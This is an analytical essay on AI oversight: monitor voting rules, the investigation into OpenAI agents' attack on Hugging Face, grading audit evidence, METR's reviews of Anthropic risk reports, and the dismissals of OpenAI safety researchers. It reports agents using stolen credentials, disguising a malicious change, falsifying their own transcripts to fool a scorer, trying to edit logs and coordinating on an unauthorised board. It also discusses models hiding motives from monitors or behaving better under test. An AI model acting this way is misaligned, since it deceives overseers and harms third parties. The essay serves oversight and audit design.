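The best evidence on resolving disagreements comes from programmes in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Norway each radiologist scores the images from 1 to 5 without consulting the other. If either gives a score of 2 or more, the two discuss whether to recall the woman for further tests, and they consult a third radiologist if they cannot agree.

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in this programme. The two radiologists disagreed about 35,818 of them. A quarter of these women were recalled after discussion, and 697 of them had cancer, which was 23% of all the cancers found by screening. A rule that required both radiologists to flag a mammogram would have missed all 697 cancers at that visit.

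Adjudication also reduced the number of women recalled to 19,780, from about 50,000 under an any-flag rule. But of the 30,242 women whom the radiologists discussed and decided not to recall, 117 developed cancer before their next screening. That is about 1 in 260, compared with about 1 in 590 among women whom neither radiologist had flagged. After adjusting for age and for whether it was a woman's first screening, the researchers estimated that the odds were 2.4 times as high for the women who were flagged but not recalled. Some of these tumours may have been invisible or absent when the radiologists looked, so the 117 cases aren't a count of mistakes. Still, the higher odds show that a flag remains evidence of risk after reviewers decide not to act on it.

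Part of the Netherlands has used the any-flag rule without adjudication. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) examined 99,013 screenings there. The first radiologist's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reading therefore found 13% more cancers, with between six and seven false alarms for each additional cancer.

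In the worked example, switching from the two-of-three rule to the any-flag rule adds about 3,000 false alarms for each extra harmful run caught. The Dutch programme's rule is practical mainly because cancer is much more common among the women it screens, at about 7 in 1,000, than harmful runs are in the example. A developer should therefore not adopt the any-flag rule just because it works for mammograms. When harmful runs are rare, the outcome depends much more on adjudication.

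The choice of second reader also matters. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading with discussion would have found 37 more cancers, raising the share caught from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two breast specialists among the eight radiologists accounted for 25 of the 37. But one woman whom the first reader had flagged was cleared in discussion and later turned out to have cancer.

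A smaller review, *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024), covers 815 women about whom radiologists at one UK screening unit had disagreed. After discussion, the unit recalled 312 of them and found 40 cancers, about one for every 20 disputed cases.

Coolen and colleagues also warn that radiologists may read images differently when they know a colleague will look at the same ones. This warning applies to people checking AI alarms too. A developer could test for this by comparing how staff judge staged alarms when they do and do not expect a second opinion.

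The comparison with medicine has limits. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years, so a screening programme eventually learns how many its rule missed, but a harmful run that every monitor passed may never be discovered. A badly misaligned agent might also try to look harmless, unlike a tumour.

### Setting the rule

Choosing a voting rule means deciding how many harmful runs to accept in exchange for fewer interruptions. A senior person responsible for safety should therefore set the rule and approve any change to it, with advice from the staff who answer alarms on how many they can handle. The decision shouldn't be left to the engineers who happen to configure the monitors. The team whose agents get paused shouldn't make it either, because every false alarm disrupts that team's work, while a missed harmful run may affect it little. Once the rule is set, an outside reviewer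 should test whether it performs as the developer claims.

Before the system starts, the developer should put in writing the highest acceptable miss rate for each kind of harm and the highest acceptable number of false alarms. Industry has a precedent in the international standard IEC 61511, which requires a plant's safety specification to state a rate of needless shutdowns, according to Ye (2020) in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*. Ye adds that safety engineers often concentrate on failures to act and are unfamiliar with the rate of needless shutdowns. AI developers seem more likely to make the opposite mistake, because staff notice a false alarm at once and may never hear about a miss. Without a written limit on misses, a developer can raise the alarm threshold a little each time people complain about false alarms.

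The log should keep every monitor's score and verdict separately, because a developer that stores only the final verdict cannot find out later which monitors were right. It should also record each monitor's version and the voting rule in use. For disputed cases, it should include who decided, when, and why, and what turned out to be true. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* would also record the state of the work that the escalation paused. Martiniussen and colleagues could trace what happened to the women whose radiologists disagreed only because Norway's records include each radiologist's own score as well as the joint decision.

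### Reviewing outvoted alarms

In the worked example, a run with one flag is harmful only about one time in 3,000, so letting it continue will usually be right. But such a run is still about 400 times as likely to be harmful as one with no flags. The Norwegian figure of 2.4 suggests that the real difference may be much smaller, because real readers' errors overlap.

A lone flag matters most when it comes from the monitor that differs from the others. If two similar monitors share a blind spot, the third monitor's flag may be the only sign of it. A majority vote would overrule that flag without revealing the mistake, just as two pressure gauges stuck at the same reading would outvote a working one.

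Staff cannot read all 2,941 outvoted alarms, and reading 60 a day at random would find a harmful run only about once every seven weeks. They will do better to start with alarms about the most serious harms, alarms from monitors with their own source of records, and repeated alarms about the same agent or task. A small random sample is still worth reading, because the most informative alarm may come from a monitor that staff have learned to ignore. Staff can do this review a day or a week later, when it no longer holds up anyone's work.

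When a harmful run is discovered some other way, staff should check which monitors had flagged it. If the same monitor is repeatedly right but outvoted, the developer should give it more weight or let it raise certain alarms alone.

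## Can reviewers trust the records they are given?

Staff can find out which monitors flagged a harmful run only if the run's log is accurate. In July 2026, some of the OpenAI agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face falsified parts of their records. Outside investigators therefore had to judge how far they could rely on evidence that the agents had been able to alter.

### Six days at OpenAI

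*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its methods as well as its findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises at the end of July. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

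The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts (records of one agent's actions and reasoning), which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used an unauthorised message board to communicate with one another. They already had some of these, so the total was about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. If they had stopped after two days, they would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts, and only those that matched OpenAI's idea of what the attack looked like.

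The team took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

The team could answer only seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added, about events between 26 June and 13 July. It could not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how agents later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The team could ask for data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems. It also could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had closed that model to its own researchers as well.

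METR had described a fuller investigation in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the causes. METR thought this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind, so it explains what the agents did much better than why they did it.

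Goyal, Cen and Ho point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that nobody else outside OpenAI investigated the attack. The attack didn't trigger California's reporting requirement because the state's law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Without OpenAI's invitation, there might have been no outside investigation.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. It also limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, while the private report contained more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit that they worried a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but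 they stand by their conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust the stated facts more than the tone, which OpenAI's comments also influenced.

### Checking the transcripts

To estimate how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing small pieces, so the team estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of that activity.

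This is a good test because it compares two sets of records that OpenAI's systems produced separately. Its weakness is that an agent communicating only through another channel would leave no message on the board to trace. The team found agents exchanging files elsewhere, but judged that this happened much less.

Accuracy was harder to check. Agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts (at least 90), apparently to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read them. Every case the team found was a small experiment and easy to spot. Many agents also looked for ways to edit or delete logs afterwards. The team saw no attempt succeed but could not rule out that some had. The doubt is greater because, by OpenAI's own account, agents had gained administrator access to the system holding the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board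 until 20 July.

Reviewers could not detect a perfect forgery. Wijk and colleagues answer that agents capable of one would probably also have left some partly successful attempts, and the team found none. That is a fair argument about these agents, but it will be weaker for later models, which may need less practice.

According to the summary in METR's *Updates*, METR argued in October that developers should treat observability tools, the software that records and displays what agents do, as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems might cover up their misbehaviour. A developer that accepted this would give agents no permission to change their own logs, have a second person approve any change to the logging software, and stop a run when its logging fails. Many companies already protect their payment systems this way.

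### AI agents as readers

Nobody could have read all the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens each. If the average was two million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words, and one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to read them.

The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team checked parts of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

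The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first analysis may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

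This matters more because about 5% of the agents in the attack had themselves run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues say their method would not have protected them against deliberate deception by the analysing agents, though they noticed none.

A charitable reader would tend to understate misconduct, so this bias gives little reason to doubt that hundreds of agents joined the attack. It gives more reason to doubt that all the falsification was minor, because that conclusion holds only if the analysing agents would have noticed and reported anything worse. The team also suspected that the analysing agents exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were.

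A future team could measure these errors by drawing, say, 200 factual claims at random from the agents' analysis and having people check each against the original transcript. If ten were wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. To find what the agents had left out, which this check would miss, the team could give a sample of transcripts to another company's model, or to people who had not seen the analysis, and compare their findings with the agents'.

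### Four grades of evidence

The investigators could test OpenAI's records against one another, but they had no independent copy. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have falsified it without an auditor noticing:

| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, the company or the provider of the model |
| 1 | Ordinary logs kept by the company or provider | The company or the provider |
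| 2 | Signed logs, with their fingerprints lodged with an outside witness | The provider, but only before it lodges the fingerprint |
| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware | Someone who has broken the security of the hardware itself |

A file's fingerprint is a short code calculated from its contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. As its agents worked, a developer could send METR the fingerprint of each hour's logs. If anyone altered an entry a week later, the log's fingerprint would no longer match the one METR received. The developer could keep the log's contents confidential until METR had a reason to see them.

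The fingerprint cannot show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it. Attested hardware addresses this by running the agent in a sealed part of a chip, which issues a signed statement of exactly which code is running. An auditor then makes three checks:

1. The statement matches the published fingerprint of the agent's code and settings.
2. The key that signed the records belongs to that sealed part of the chip.
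3. Each important record appears in the log whose fingerprint the outside witness holds.

Even then, the auditor knows only which code ran, and that code may have behaved badly. The method also relies on the chip's manufacturer. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that a purely mathematical alternative, in which a computer proves that it ran a model correctly, is not ready for the largest models. Stronger records also last longer, and some contain personal data, so Ghanem and Al-Bander would protect only the records that an auditor's conclusion depends on.

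The OpenAI transcripts would get grade 1 at best. Even that grade assumes that an agent cannot edit its own log, a condition that more than 7% of the transcripts did not meet. *The agents used better integrity primitives than their…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's can prove that the transcripts are complete and unaltered. It proposes that the program carrying out an agent's commands should run beyond the agent's reach and sign a record of each command. Of these measures, this is the most useful for a developer to adopt first, because an outside witness would preserve false entries as well as true ones.

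The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it does not require protection against tampering.

### Can more data make up for less access?

A reviewer who suspects that a company is supplying false answers might ask for more answers and look for inconsistencies. Goyal and colleagues tested this approach on 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A dishonest developer sometimes received one query but reported the classifier's response to a different input. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these swaps, varying its size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the classifier's internal activity it had access to.

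Seeing the internal activity, especially near the input, was decisive for judging whether answers were genuine. But for estimating whether a program treated two groups of people differently, more queries and a larger detector helped more than internal access. A company that refuses access could therefore offer extra data when the question is fairness, but extra data would be a poor substitute when the question is whether its answers are genuine.

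The result may not carry over directly to AI agents. The classifiers were tiny, and the researchers trained the detector on examples where they knew which responses were false. A real reviewer seldom has such examples, and a dishonest enough company could also falsify the internal activity.

### Integrity and coverage

An authentic record can still mislead a reviewer about how much it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander take their examples from Certisyn, a company that sells verification services and measured its own register of 3,413 public web addresses. Certisyn fingerprinted the pages at these addresses on different occasions. The fingerprint had changed for 298 pages, but 294 of those pages were still exactly the same length. A log that recorded only page lengths would have missed almost 99% of these changes, even if it had been signed or produced in attested hardware.

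Certisyn also excluded 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software stopped reading exactly at its limit of about 8.4 million bytes. The fingerprint of such a page is correct only for the part the software read.

These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and web pages differ from agent logs, but the distinction also applies to monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that Rein and Kaufman estimated OpenAI's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as strong. Even a complete and unaltered archive of the monitors' verdicts would contain nothing about the other 6% to 25%.

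Ghanem and Al-Bander would attach a statement of scope to every record that supports an auditor's conclusion. It would list the population the record came from, anything left out and why, and whether the system finished making the observation. Without this statement, the auditor could draw conclusions only about what the system observed. The auditor would also publish the share of important records that had one. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the statement separate from the grade because a complete record may be easy to forge and an incomplete one may be impossible to forge.

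The METR and Redwood investigation did well by this standard. Its report gives the dates, the searches OpenAI used to select the transcripts, and estimates of what was missing. Readers can therefore judge fairly well how far its conclusions extend, even though the records could have been altered.

### Grading control, technology and evidence together

Good records don't help much if the auditor is unwilling to report a fault or uses tools that cannot see it. That is why Ghanem and Al-Bander grade control and shared technology as well as evidence:

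| Grade | Control | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions and tools |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | Another company's model and tools, with at most a shared cloud service |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate source of data |

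If either side refuses to disclose its technology, the audit scores at most 1 for technology. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because any one weakness is enough to produce an undeserved clean report. A compliant auditor will approve any report, an auditor using the same model as the agent will miss what the agent missed, and altered records can support any account of what happened.

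On these scales, the Hugging Face investigation would get about 2 for control, since the team was separate from OpenAI but had no enforceable right of access. It would get at most 1 for evidence. For technology it would get 0 wherever GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of other GPT-5.6 Sol agents and nobody checked the result. The overall grade would be 0, the same as if OpenAI had let its agents report on themselves, which is unfair because the investigation established so much. The grade is more useful for locating the weak point, which here was technology. Having another company's model read the transcripts would have been easier than building attested hardware.

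### Auditing a purchasing agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the grades with an imaginary agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and reports any mismatches. They consider three ways to audit it. In the simplest, the agent reports on its own work each month. In the second, the company's internal auditors repeat the matching with another agent from the same model family, using the provider's ordinary logs. In the third, an outside firm uses another vendor's model and a set of fixed matching rules, and the records come from attested hardware.

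The table gives the share of faults that each audit would find and report, out of those the purchasing agent had missed:

| Fault | Self-report (overall grade 0) | Internal audit (0) | External audit (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress a warning | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A supplier sends a duplicate invoice with altered payee details | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
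| An employee rewrites the log afterwards | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly coordinate | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

If the purchasing agent misses 1,000 hidden instructions, the calculation assumes that the second agent fails for the same reason in 900 of those cases. The second agent catches about 99 of the other 100. The calculation also assumes that the internal auditors report 60% of those catches, which is about 59 of the original 1,000, or 5.9%. The auditors find none of the faults in the last two rows, because in this model ordinary logs contain no usable trace of them.

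The external audit has an assumed overlap of only 50 cases in 1,000. The outside firm's technology catches about 859 of the remaining 950, and the firm reports 90% of those, or 773. The fixed rules catch every duplicate invoice, and the witnessed log exposes any rewriting, so only the 90% reporting rate limits those two results.

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these inputs rather than measuring them in a real audit. They show that the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7% if the overlap and the reporting rate varied within a plausible range. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the outside firm's model overlaps with the agent as much as models from different vendors appear to. The external audit still detected far more in every version they tried, but they warn against quoting the figures as expected detection rates for any real system.

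The reporting rates look especially doubtful. The calculation assumes that the external firm, which the company hires and pays, reports 90% of what it finds. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors paid by the plants reported at most 12% of the violations (7 in every 59). At that rate, the external audit would report about 10% of hidden instructions instead of 77.3%.

This also affects the paper's comparison of outside and internal reviewers. An outside firm that used the agent's own model family and witnessed logs would catch 8.9% of the faults it was worst at catching. An internal team with separate technology and attested records would catch 51.6%. The comparison suggests that a company should pay for different technology before it pays for an outside firm. But the technology is worth having only if the team is free to report what it finds. If the team reported only one finding in ten, its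 51.6% would drop below the outside firm's 8.9%.

### Limits of the weakest-part rule

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge the problems with reducing three grades to the lowest one. The rule treats a 2 for control as comparable to a 2 for evidence, though nothing guarantees this. If they had divided one of the scales more finely, some audits would have received a different grade even though the audits themselves were the same.

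They compared several rules on all 64 combinations of the three grades, judging each combination on the fault it was worst at finding. Averaging the grades made an audit look better than the model's own result in 59 of the 64 cases. Taking the lowest grade did so in 17, and multiplying the grades together did so in 10. Multiplication also ranked the audits slightly more accurately than the lowest grade did, but it made more of them look worse than they were (22, compared with 15). This is a strong case against averaging and a modest one for the lowest grade, whose main advantage is that it is easy to understand.

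Audits with the same overall grade can surface very different shares of faults. The internal team with separate technology and attested records gets 1 overall because of its weak control grade, but it surfaces at least 51.6% of each kind of fault. An auditor appointed by a regulator, with equally separate technology but ordinary logs, also gets 1 and surfaces none of the log rewriting or secret coordination. The paper suggests a minimum of 2 on all three scales for high-risk systems. However, an audit that just meets this minimum surfaces only 45.8% of the kind of fault it is worst at surfacing, which is lower than the internal team's 51.6%, even though that team doesn't meet the minimum. The paper therefore calls the minimums placeholders and recommends that auditors publish all three grades along with the lowest.

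The results also depend on which faults the example includes. None of the four faults requires attested hardware to detect, so grade 2 evidence works as well as grade 3 throughout. If the provider might also fabricate records before lodging their fingerprints, no audit with evidence below grade 3 would detect that fault.

The model also leaves out false alarms, so an auditor who flagged every invoice would appear perfect. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to publish their false alarm rate beside their detection rate wherever someone has measured both. To replace the assumed numbers, they propose planting known faults in test agents and counting how many each kind of auditor finds.

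## What happens when reviewers and the company disagree?

When an auditor is tested on planted faults, whoever planted them knows how many the auditor missed. No one has a complete list of the faults in a real monitoring system, so a company can reject a reviewer's finding, and it may be right to. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and they are the fullest public record of such disagreements.

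| Review published | Subject | Anthropic's rating of the risk | Days since Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low | 0 |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | 29 |
| 8 May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Very low | At least 69 |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Low | 67 |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Low | 83 |

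### October 2025: a dispute about monitoring

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review from METR.

The case rested on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the overall conclusion but disputes part of the second claim, on which much of the case for monitoring depended.

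Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would need to plan its deception in words, so signs of it would appear somewhere. METR answered that a model might keep quiet about a bad motive without any planning, especially if training had taught it not to write such things down. A monitor reading its reasoning would then find no sign of the motive. METR therefore thought Anthropic might be overconfident about its monitoring, though it considered this kind of hidden motive unlikely in models as limited as Opus 4.

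The most useful change came from a follow-up question. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, and Anthropic replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers against what its employees believed. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had done only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little checking for a list of assumptions on which the whole review relied.

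An earlier version of the review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version raises 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. Anthropic evidently fixed many of the original issues, but METR published only the final version, so readers cannot see most of its original objections.

METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on incidents that people had identified. METR had considered running its own collection of agent misbehaviour through the monitors, but the examples did not closely match what the monitors were designed to detect. It therefore relied on evidence from Anthropic about the monitors' accuracy. It also asked the company to put more effort into recording incidents, because finding no concerning incidents is a weak argument if a company has not looked hard for them.

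### March and May 2026: right answer, weak argument

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 again put the risk at very low but not negligible. METR again agreed with that conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. It thought the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behaved better because of it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more.

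This dispute was about testing before release, but it matters for monitoring because monitors have to catch whatever the tests miss. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence if somebody would have noticed an incident, but Anthropic took about three months to notice that its models had hacked real websites.

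METR's review of the February Risk Report was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR said the report did not adequately support this. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, and METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Its argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

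The sample size is a more serious problem than the miscount. Suppose 16 people answer such a survey and none of them thinks the model could do their job. At 95% confidence, as many as 17% of all staff might still think it could. If one of the 16 had left the question blank, that upper limit would rise only to 18%.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them. The updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still says that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

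In March and May, METR published its original review beside the updated one, listed the differences in an appendix, and recommended the original to readers. This is a clear improvement on what happened in October 2025. Readers who see only the final version may credit the company with an argument that its reviewer helped to repair. The original shows how well the company argues without help, and readers need to know that when they judge reports that nobody reviews.

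Three agreements in a row are weak evidence of what METR would do if it thought a conclusion was wrong, since Anthropic may have been right each time. METR's 2025 review defined a "critical" issue as one severe enough that it would probably change the conclusion, and found none. Such a finding would be more convincing if the reviewer stated, before seeing the evidence, which results would count as critical.

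### The August report

On 14 August, Anthropic published its next Risk Report, with the higher rating for misalignment. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for automated research stayed at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because models now score too high on Anthropic's best tests for the tests to measure further progress. The February report had argued for "very low", however, so this rating seems to have risen too.

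METR reviewed the misalignment section in October and the section on automated research in November. In May it had accused Anthropic of overlooking the possibility that the company's progress had sped up, and by November it had estimated the size of the speedup.

In 2025, readers got Anthropic's argument and METR's objections on the same day, but in 2026 they waited up to 12 weeks for the objections. Anthropic could again give METR a draft early enough for both documents to appear together. In 2025, METR started its official review 69 days before publication.

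### What a reviewer can do when nobody listens

The simplest course is to publish the disagreement, as METR did in May, but the contract has to allow it. In 2025, METR's confidentiality agreement let Anthropic check the review before publication. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR had an informal understanding that the check was for leaks and gave the company no say over conclusions. An informal understanding might offer little protection with a less cooperative company, so these limits should be written into the contract.

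A reviewer who cannot reveal redacted material can still comment on the redactions. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to assess the scope of its redactions, the reasons for them, the balance between commercial interests and transparency, and whether the redactions affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found them justified and accurately marked, but asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how its models differed in capability. Anthropic added some of this to the public version.

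A reviewer's assurance about redactions is most useful when it appears in every report. METR gave one in its report on four developers. If METR left it out of a later report, regular readers would know something was wrong, even though METR had disclosed no secret.

The reviewer can next go to the company's board. Transluce can already do this at OpenAI, and at Anthropic a reviewer could write to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A board can overrule managers who are blocking a review, but it will be less help if it approved the decision in dispute.

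A reviewer can take a disagreement outside the company, to a regulator or a legislature. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. A witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement may have to leave out the most important facts, so review contracts should exempt reports to public authorities.

Finally, a reviewer can withdraw. The reviewer then loses its access, and its departure may suit a company that wanted less scrutiny. Withdrawing puts pressure on the company only if the reviewer can say publicly that it has left and why.

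### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak, METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak adds that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

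Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In their joint letter, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

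Wang's dispute with the company is about an executive's email. She says she needed access to the inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to revoke it afterwards. According to the letter, as reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, she notified an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message.

OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that they did so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations, including that it keep its promises to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

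According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. Their opinion is weak evidence, because they had not seen the company's investigation. Both accounts could also be partly true, since somebody whose job is to brief an evaluator can break a rule while doing it. But OpenAI has given so little detail that its version is hard to check. The letter says that the researchers talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts, and OpenAI could confirm or deny that without revealing anything sensitive.

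The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not cut METR off, and named it as one of its four assessors less than six weeks after the letter. The researchers also feared that colleagues would stop speaking openly, which is much harder to test because employees who decide to keep quiet leave no record.

A developer could reduce the risk on both sides by giving every employee who deals with reviewers written rules about what they may share. Before dismissing an employee over contact with reviewers, it could have someone outside management examine the evidence.

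### How financial auditors disagree with a client

Financial auditors face the same conflict with the companies that hire them, and international auditing standards give them three alternatives to a clean opinion. The last column shows how each applies to a company's claims about its monitoring.

| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | Possible equivalent for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | The accounts are sound except for a material problem in one area | The monitoring works as claimed, except on one type of deployment |
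| Adverse | Errors are so widespread that the accounts are misleading | The monitors miss far more than the company claims |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion | The company withheld the logs |

Fixed categories make it harder to hide bad news in careful wording. They would need some adjustment for AI, though, because METR's review in May fits none of them. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the evidence Anthropic gave for it. A single opinion would have left out one of those judgments, so a reviewer should give two opinions, one on whether the company's claim is true and another on whether the company has shown that it is.

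Much of a financial auditor's influence over a company comes from the law. US securities regulators generally do not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor issues an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, so the company has a strong reason to fix the problem before filing. No such rule stops an AI developer from releasing a model after a bad review.

When a listed US company changes its financial auditor, it must announce the change within four business days, disclose any important recent disagreements with the former auditor, and ask that auditor for a letter stating whether the company's account is correct. AI developers could adopt this rule by contract almost immediately, and it would make a reviewer's threat to withdraw much more credible.

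### Do two auditors do better than one?

France requires companies that publish consolidated accounts (accounts for a whole corporate group) to appoint at least two auditors from separate firms. The firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a joint report. If they cannot agree, EU law requires each to state its opinion in a separate paragraph and explain the disagreement.

The evidence that joint audits improve quality is mixed. *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?* (Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues, 2012) found signs of higher-quality accounts among Swedish companies that had chosen joint audits, but careful companies may be more likely to pay for a second auditor. Denmark offers a better comparison because it dropped its joint audit requirement in 2005. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) found that joint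 audits there cost more, with no clear difference in quality. Quality is hard to measure in both studies because researchers have to infer it from patterns in the published accounts.

A second auditor could make an audit worse. In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) show with a mathematical model that when a large firm works with a much less capable one, each may rely on the other's effort.

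How the reviewers divide the work may explain some of the disappointing results. Suppose a monitoring system has one serious gap, and each of two reviewers has a 60% chance of finding it if they examine the part that contains it. If each examines a different half of the system, only one of them examines the part with the gap, so the chance of finding it is still 60%. If both examine everything and their misses are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.4², or 84%, for about twice the work. A developer that wants a second opinion therefore needs both reviewers to examine at least the most important parts. The reviewers should also write down their findings before comparing them, or the more confident one may talk the other out of a correct objection.

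### When two outside reviewers reach opposite conclusions

When reviewers give their views in separate paragraphs, readers can see that two experts disagree, but someone else has to make the decision. If METR concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was good enough for a new model and Apollo concluded that it was not, OpenAI could release the model and quote METR.

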